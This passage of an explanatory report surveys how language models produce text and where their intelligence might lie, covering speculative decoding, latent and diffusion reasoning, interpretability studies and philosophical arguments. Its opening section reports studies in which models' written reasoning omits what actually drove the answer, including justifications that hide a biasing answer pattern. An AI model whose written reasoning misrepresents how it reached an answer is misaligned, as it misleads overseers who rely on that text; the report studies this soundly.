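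Written reasoning can be useful without accurately recording how the model reached its answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) gives an example of how researchers can test whether the answer depends on a written step. A model has written that a girl with 5 apples buys 3 more and has 8. The researchers change the step so that she buys 7 and has 12. If the model continues with 12, its answer depends on the written step. If it points out the mistake, it has read the step and rejected it. If it continues with 8 and no comment, it must have got the 8 from somewhere else, such as the original question.

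Silent recovery of this kind can be common. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), models from the DeepSeek-R1 family gave the correct final answer to 55% to 78% of school mathematics problems even though an inserted error remained in their reasoning. They openly corrected the error in fewer than 6% of cases. Qwen3-4B visibly backtracked and recovered in 43% of these problems and 82% of a harder set. The researchers tested whether the R1 models had ignored the reasoning and solved the problem again at the end, and concluded that the models had instead corrected the error internally. Either way, a reader who followed the written steps would reach a different answer from the model's.

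The written steps can also leave out what influenced the answer. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions in which the correct option was always "A". The models became more likely to choose "A" on a new question and wrote plausible justifications that rarely mentioned the pattern.

Written reasoning can still be useful despite these findings. School problems are often easy enough for a model to solve without using every step it writes. A model relies much more on what it writes in a calculation with hundreds of dependent steps, because it can't do all the work in a single pass. The text is therefore better evidence of how the model reached its answer when the model could not have reached it without writing.

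### Drafting several tokens at once

Speculative decoding speeds up the loop without changing the probabilities of the texts it produces. A small, fast model drafts a few tokens one by one. The large model then processes them in parallel, as it would a prompt, and gets its own probabilities for each position in a single pass. Let q(x) be the small model's probability for a token x and p(x) the large model's, both after temperature and truncation. The software checks the drafted tokens in order:

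1. It accepts a drafted token x with probability min(1, p(x) ÷ q(x)).
2. If it rejects the token, it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement with probabilities proportional to max(0, p(x) − q(x)).
3. If it accepts the whole draft, it draws one more token from the large model's last list of scores.

Suppose the large model gives "8" a probability of 0.7 and "6" 0.3, while the small model gives them 0.4 and 0.6. The small model drafts "8" 40% of the time, and the software always accepts it. It drafts "6" 60% of the time, and the software accepts half of these drafts, or 30% of all cases. In the remaining 30%, the software rejects "6" and replaces it with "8", the only token to which the large model gives a higher probability than the small one does. "8" therefore appears 70% of the time and "6" 30%, the same as if the large model had been used alone.

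The same reasoning works for any vocabulary. The software drafts and accepts x with probability q(x) × min(1, p(x) ÷ q(x)), which equals min(p(x), q(x)). The probability that it rejects a draft and then draws x is max(0, p(x) − q(x)), because the total probability of a rejection equals the sum of these differences over all tokens. The two probabilities add up to p(x).

If the software accepts each token of a four-token draft with a probability of 0.8, each pass of the large model yields an average of 3.4 tokens instead of one. The software often accepts drafted tokens because many tokens, such as the rest of a word, are almost certain. The gain is smaller when a server is busy, because the large model also uses computation on tokens that the software rejects. Speculative decoding is routine in 2026, and widely used server programs such as vLLM include it.

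In multi-token prediction, the model itself learns to predict tokens beyond the next one. Accepting these extra tokens unchecked would be risky. If a sentence could continue with "New York" or "Los Angeles", separate draws for the two positions could produce "New Angeles". Developers therefore often use the extra tokens as drafts that speculative decoding then checks. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has an extra module that predicts one additional token. Its developers reported that 85% to 90% of these tokens passed the check, which made generation about 1.8 times as fast. Some developers use multi-token prediction only in training, where the extra predictions give the model more to learn from.

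### Reasoning in vectors

Choosing a token discards most of what the final vector contains. Some experimental models instead feed a vector back into the network, or run the same layers repeatedly, before they write anything. This adds computation without converting each intermediate result into a token.

Such models can also switch answers while reasoning. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) tracked which option a model favored as it worked on multiple-choice questions. In 32% of cases, the model favored one answer for at least three steps, then switched to another and kept it. Accuracy was 34% higher in these cases than in the rest. In 72% of the switches, the abandoned answer was the wrong option most similar in meaning to the question, compared with the 25% expected by chance. This fits the idea that the model starts with a superficial match and then rejects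 it. But only 52% of the switches led to the correct answer, and the comparison doesn't prove that switching caused the higher accuracy.

*Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning* (2025) trained a model to recover from errors in its vectors. At random steps during training, the researchers corrupted some of the values the model had computed, so it could succeed only by detecting and correcting the errors. This is similar to training a text model to continue from failed attempts.

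Reasoning in vectors remains mainly a research method in 2026. Its intermediate steps are hard for people to check, whereas anyone can read written reasoning, although the tests with inserted errors show that it can be misleading. The usual training on text also doesn't supply correct vectors for the model to imitate.

### Diffusion models

Diffusion language models can fill in words in any order, rather than from left to right. A typical one starts with a row of blanks and predicts all of them at once. It keeps the predictions to which it assigns the highest probability, then runs again, using those words to help predict the remaining blanks. Some versions can also replace words they have already filled in, which lets them correct early mistakes.

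A model that fills 100 blanks in 10 rounds needs a tenth as many passes as one that writes token by token, though each pass processes the whole passage. Filling many blanks in the same round brings back the "New Angeles" problem. Using more rounds reduces the problem but also reduces the gain in speed. The ordinary key-value cache doesn't work here without changes, because each position can draw on words to its right, so a new word anywhere in the passage can change the keys and values everywhere else.

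Diffusion models are sold commercially but remain a small part of the market. The company Inception has sold access to its Mercury models since 2025, promoting them mainly for their speed, and Google showed an experimental model, Gemini Diffusion, the same year. The open models whose designs this report has described, including DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3, still generate text from left to right.

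## Which part of the process could be the site of intelligence

The "site of intelligence" can mean where the model stores knowledge, where it works out an answer, or what, if anything, deserves to be called intelligent for doing so. For the spider prompt, the weights store the knowledge that spiders have eight legs, whether or not anyone asks about spiders. The model works out the answer in its activations, as the swap of "spider" for "ant" showed. Measurements alone can't settle what deserves to be called intelligent, because that also depends on what one means by intelligence.

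People easily mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another. A model's weights hold its knowledge, but that doesn't show that the weights are intelligent, since an encyclopedia also holds knowledge. Researchers who edited a fact in one layer showed that the layer could influence the answer. This didn't establish that the model stored the fact there.

Developers also disagree in practice. *The War for the Soul of AI* (von Csefalvay, 2026) gives the example of turning a plain English request into a database query. One team might train a larger model, while others might combine several models, improve the prompt, fine-tune on similar queries, or let the model compute for longer. The paper describes five camps, which place intelligence in weights, composition, context, adaptation and inference. All these methods can work, so the success of one is poor evidence that intelligence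 is located in the part of the process it targets.

### The weights

The best argument for locating intelligence in the weights is that a capable model would produce gibberish if its weights were replaced with random ones, even with the same architecture, prompt and sampler. Von Csefalvay attributes this view to "scalers", who expect larger models to be more intelligent.

The main objection is that weights on a disk do nothing. The philosopher David Chalmers also argues that people aren't talking to the model itself. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) summarizes his reasons: a model is an abstract function, it doesn't change during a conversation, and it behaves too differently across conversations to have one coherent character.

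François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, taking into account what a system already knows and how much experience it gets. Developers can make a system highly skilled at a task by giving it enough examples, so skill alone isn't evidence of intelligence by this definition.

By Chollet's definition, fixed weights are a product of learning but acquire no new skills. Training does acquire skills, but only from trillions of tokens. In-context learning can require far less data, as when models in Zeng and Wang's experiments inferred a reversed rule from a single mistake. That adaptation happens in the activations, using an ability that training put into the weights. The definition therefore fits the running model better than the stored one, though people who call an expert intelligent for what she can already do may not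 accept it.

### The computation in a forward pass

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) argues that whether a system is intelligent depends partly on how it produces its answers, which is a reason to look at the computation. Block imagines a machine whose programmers have stored every sensible conversation up to a certain length. The machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the same lines as the current one and gives the next line. It would behave like an intelligent speaker, but Block argues that it would have no intelligence of its own.

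A language model can't be a lookup table like Block's. Even if only one in 10⁸⁰ of the 10¹⁰⁰ possible 20-token strings mentioned earlier made sense, there would be 10²⁰ sensible strings, far more than the roughly 8 × 10⁹ weights in Llama 3.1 8B. The model therefore has to compute most of its answers. This doesn't prove that it computes them intelligently, because a large collection of shallow rules would also take up much less space than Block's table.

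Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, look for evidence of something better than shallow rules. They start from Wittgenstein's idea that one kind of understanding consists in seeing connections, and distinguish three levels:

- **Conceptual understanding** connects different descriptions of the same thing. Claude 3 Sonnet had a feature that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When researchers strengthened it, the model brought up the bridge in answers to unrelated questions.
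- **State-of-the-world understanding** connects concepts into facts and can keep track of changes. Othello-GPT, a transformer trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, represented the state of all 64 squares. When researchers edited a square in its activations, it predicted moves that fit the altered board.
- **Principled understanding** replaces many separate facts with a rule that connects them.

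The main example of the third level is a one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues trained in 2023. Its task was to add numbers, with the sum starting again from 0 after 112, so 55 + 71 gives 126 − 113 = 13. The model first memorized its training examples and did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the training set, its accuracy on new examples rose to nearly 100%.

It had learned to represent numbers as rotations around a circle. In simplified form, the score for a candidate answer c to a + b is

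score(c) = sum over k of cos(2πk(a + b − c) ÷ 113)

Here k is the number of times the numbers from 0 to 113 wrap around the circle. With k = 1, the right answer, 13, scores 1 and its neighbor 14 scores 0.998, so they are hard to tell apart. Higher values of k separate neighbors better but also give high scores to some numbers far from the answer. The model combined five values of k, and only the right answer scored high on all of them. The method works for any addition of this kind, so the model could solve ones it had never seen.

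Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that large models are usually less tidy, often combining many simple mechanisms that would each be unreliable alone. In one study they cite, a circuit handled the logical form of an argument correctly, but other mechanisms that responded to the argument's content could override it. The model was less likely to accept a valid argument about apples if its premises were implausible.

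Some critics conclude from this lack of simple principles that models don't understand. Beckmann and Queloz reply that people need simple principles because their working memory is small, whereas a model can use thousands of separate rules. This explains why a model can do without simple principles, but it is a weak defense in the apple case, where the extra mechanisms led to wrong judgments.

Even if the computation is the right kind, a single forward pass may be too little to call intelligent, because writing a long argument takes thousands of them.

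### Searle's room

John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) argues that no computation is sufficient for understanding. In its thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows English rules for manipulating Chinese characters. His answers satisfy the Chinese speakers outside, but he still doesn't understand Chinese. The story fits a transformer because a person with enough time and paper could do all its arithmetic by hand. The weights would be part of the rulebook, and the activations would be notes on scratch paper.

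According to the systems reply, the man is only part of a system, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorize the rules, do the work in his head, and still not understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply can say that the memorized program would then be a second system, whose understanding the man doesn't share.

The model doesn't work like a simple version of the room, in which the rules only match Chinese characters with other Chinese characters. When Claude gave the Chinese antonym of "small", for example, its answer depended on an intermediate concept that a lens showed in English. Searle could accept this and call the concept one more meaningless symbol, so the experiment doesn't settle the dispute. The systems reply is still relevant to where intelligence could be, because the whole system might understand a text even if no single head, layer or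 processor does.

### One component: the attention output projection

Shao and Wu (2025), in *Who Reasons in the Large Language Models?*, propose that the most important component for reasoning is attention's output projections, the W_O matrices that turn the heads' results into additions to the residual stream. They support this with four tests.

The first compares ordinary models with versions fine-tuned on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. In the models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the output projections changed at least twice as much as any other component. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, they changed the second most.

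In the second test, Shao and Wu moved parts of the reasoning version of the 1.5-billion-parameter model into the ordinary version, without further training. They tested the combinations on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems:

| Parts taken from the reasoning model | Problems solved | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2,421 |
| Output projections | 6 | 5,418 |
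| Query, key and value matrices | 0 | 2,058 |
| Feed-forward layers | 0 | 15,532 |
| Everything | 7 | 11,892 |

At 7 billion parameters, moving the output projections made the answers longer but brought no notable improvement on difficult problems. Shao and Wu suspect that the normalization weights of the two larger models were incompatible.

They therefore used a third test for larger models. They fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 examples of written reasoning, allowing only some of the weights to change. The normalization weights could change in every version.

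| Parts trained | Weights trained | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | none | 16.7% | 83.6% | 48.5% |
| Embedding and unembedding | 1.5 billion | 20.0% | 75.6% | 44.4% |
| These plus output projections | 3.2 billion | 36.7% | 89.0% | 52.0% |
| These plus all attention matrices | 5.6 billion | 30.0% | 88.6% | 52.5% |
| Everything | 32.8 billion | 36.7% | 90.6% | 59.1% |

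Training the output projections along with the tables matched full training on AIME and came close on MATH-500, another set of mathematics problems. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it produced only about a third of the gain from full training. It was more than three times as fast as full training.

These results show that changing the output projections can be enough to improve reasoning a good deal, but not that reasoning happens there. The table has no version in which only the feed-forward layers, or only the value matrices, were trained along with the embedding and unembedding tables. Either might have worked as well. A head's output depends on the product of its value and output matrices, so training could have made part of the same change in the value matrices instead.

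The transplanted matrices may also have transferred a habit rather than an ability. The improved small model wrote more than twice as much as the original, and adding the word "Wait" has helped other models use abilities they already had. Longer answers alone were not enough, since they didn't help at 7 billion parameters. But every version that improved still relied on the other components to read the problem, recall the relevant mathematics and do the calculations.

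In the fourth test, Shao and Wu disabled one component at a time in layers 5 to 30 of a 64-layer model. The model could still hold a conversation without the output projections but produced nonsense without the query, key or feed-forward matrices. They conjecture from this that output projections are mainly responsible for reasoning and the other components for conversation.

The way attention is computed undermines this division. If W_O is zero, the heads in that layer add nothing to the residual stream, so their queries and keys have no effect. A model that can converse without W_O in these layers therefore doesn't need their queries and keys for conversation. Disabling only the queries or keys probably did more harm because the heads kept adding to the residual stream, but with the wrong mixture of information. Shao and Wu call this evidence weaker than the rest. They show one conversation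 and report similar patterns in others.

### The arrangement of the vectors

In *Analyzing Transformer Dynamics as Movement through Embedding Space*, Singh (2023) argues that a model's knowledge, intelligence and skills are embodied in the arrangement of the vectors that represent tokens and contexts, rather than in particular neurons or layers. He treats all these vectors as points in one space. The model combines the prompt into a single final vector, whose position relative to the tokens' vectors determines the probability of each possible next token. With a fixed selection rule, the arrangement of the points therefore determines how the model continues any text.

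This accounts well for abilities that depend on many components at once. In the toy model from the start of this report, the answer "8" depended on where attention and the feed-forward step had together moved the vector. But the conclusion comes close to restating what needs to be explained. Singh himself says that the architecture and weights determine the arrangement, so explaining why a vector ends up near "8" and not "6" still requires describing what the layers did.

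Singh also infers that all layers work at the same level of abstraction, since the model adds and compares their vectors in the same space. That doesn't follow, because layers at different depths can use different directions in the same space, which is why the logit lens often fails in the middle layers.

### The model together with its text

Intelligence could also lie in the loop in which the model writes text and then reads it. Von Csefalvay's inference camp, which relies on giving models more computation while they answer, comes closest to this view. The best argument for it is that some calculations are too long for a single pass, so the model can't do them without writing text and reading it back.

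*The Extended Mind* (1998), by Andy Clark and David Chalmers, offers a philosophical argument for including the text. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes useful information in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, while another visitor, Inga, remembers it. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does the same job for Otto as memory does for Inga, so it is part of his mind. For this to hold, he must always have the notebook with him, find things in it easily, and trust what it contains.

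A model's written reasoning meets the first two conditions well, at least while it fits in the context, because attention can retrieve it at every later position. Whether it meets the condition of trust is more doubtful, because models from the DeepSeek-R1 family often reached the right answer despite an uncorrected error in their reasoning. The text therefore resembles Otto's notebook most closely in long calculations that the model couldn't do without writing out the steps.

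Critics of the extended mind thesis object that a thing doesn't become part of a person's mind just because the person uses it. The boundary is especially hard to draw for language models, because attention handles a user's notes in the same way as the model's own. If being available to attention were enough to make text part of the model's mind, everything the user pasted into the prompt would be part of it too.

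### The wider system

Still others look for intelligence beyond a single model. Von Csefalvay's composition camp expects it to come from combinations of models and tools. The psychologist Alison Gopnik compares language models to libraries and print, which are also technologies for passing on what other people have learned. On her view, much of what looks like the model's intelligence belongs to the people who wrote the training text.

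The mechanism partly supports locating intelligence in the wider system, since pretraining depends on text written by people and separate programs run the tools. But two models with the same tools and similar training text can still differ greatly in what they can do, and the wider system explains this difference less well than it explains where the material comes from. Training on rewarded attempts also lets a model learn from its own solutions, not only from existing text.

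### What a user is talking to

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), Chalmers asks what a user's conversation partner is. He avoids claiming that it has real beliefs and instead uses the term "quasi-belief". A system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behavior as that of something that holds the belief. The blog post *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) quotes his warning that quasi-beliefs are easy to have, since even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has them.

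The hardware is a poor candidate for the conversation partner because different data centers can handle successive replies, and one processor can serve many conversations at once. A better candidate is a virtual instance, the model as it runs in one conversation on any hardware. According to the forum post *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?*, Chalmers compares this to a website's shopping cart, which is real and lasting even though computers around the world implement it. Because a service can switch models partway through a conversation, he ultimately prefers a thread, a series of instances that each take over the conversation from the one before.

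The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks the lasting conversation partner is an illusion. In his view, only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one step with the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that attention provides much richer connections. In Llama 3 70B, they count 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 links from 100 earlier tokens to the next one, each carrying 128 numbers. These links can carry a plan, such as which word will end a rhyme.

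This reply shows that later steps use the model's earlier intermediate results. But it weakens Birch's position less than it would appear from the numbers, because the same weights can rebuild those results from the transcript. Beckmann and Butlin acknowledge this when they discuss conversations that move to a new server.

Their argument is stronger against threads. Suppose one model has planned to end a line with "rabbit" and another takes over after "His hunger". The new model has to compute its own keys and values from the text, and might end the line with "habit" instead. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that such a conversation involves two minds in succession.

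Another possibility is that a mind is a persona, a stable character that a model adopts. In one study, researchers had three models play 275 roles and averaged the activations for each. Capturing 70% of the variation between roles took 4 directions in Gemma 2 27B, 8 in Qwen 3 32B and 19 in Llama 3.3 70B. Personas therefore seem to have some identifiable structure inside a model. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* raises the difficulty that a prompt to act as a villain can immediately reverse a model's quasi-beliefs.

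An answer to Chalmers's question wouldn't show that the conversation partner is intelligent. Block's lookup machine could also keep up a consistent conversation, and one could attribute quasi-beliefs to it.

### Whether intelligence has a location

Von Csefalvay leans toward thinking the question is mistaken. A closed hand makes a fist, but the fist isn't in the fingers or the palm, and it doesn't go anywhere when the hand opens. Intelligence may likewise be something that weights, text and computation do together. This view fits the mechanism well, since even answering the spider prompt takes stored knowledge, attention, feed-forward layers and a final scoring step.

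Even if intelligence has no single location, some parts of the process matter more than others. Removing induction heads does far more damage to the copying of repeated sequences than removing the same number of other heads. Nanda and colleagues removed the circuit for rotations from their addition model and tested the rest, then removed the rest and tested the circuit. This is better evidence than a single ablation because it can show whether a part can do the task without the others, as well as whether the others need it.

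Such results can locate a particular ability, at least partly, but different abilities depend on different parts. A part would have to matter for a wide range of abilities to be a site of intelligence in general. The patterns that Anthropic's researchers found with the Jacobian lens come closest, because removing them made the model worse at several kinds of flexible task but left its performance on simpler ones mostly intact. But these patterns are activations that span more than half of the model's layers and that many components write and read, so they don't identify any one component as the place where the model thinks.
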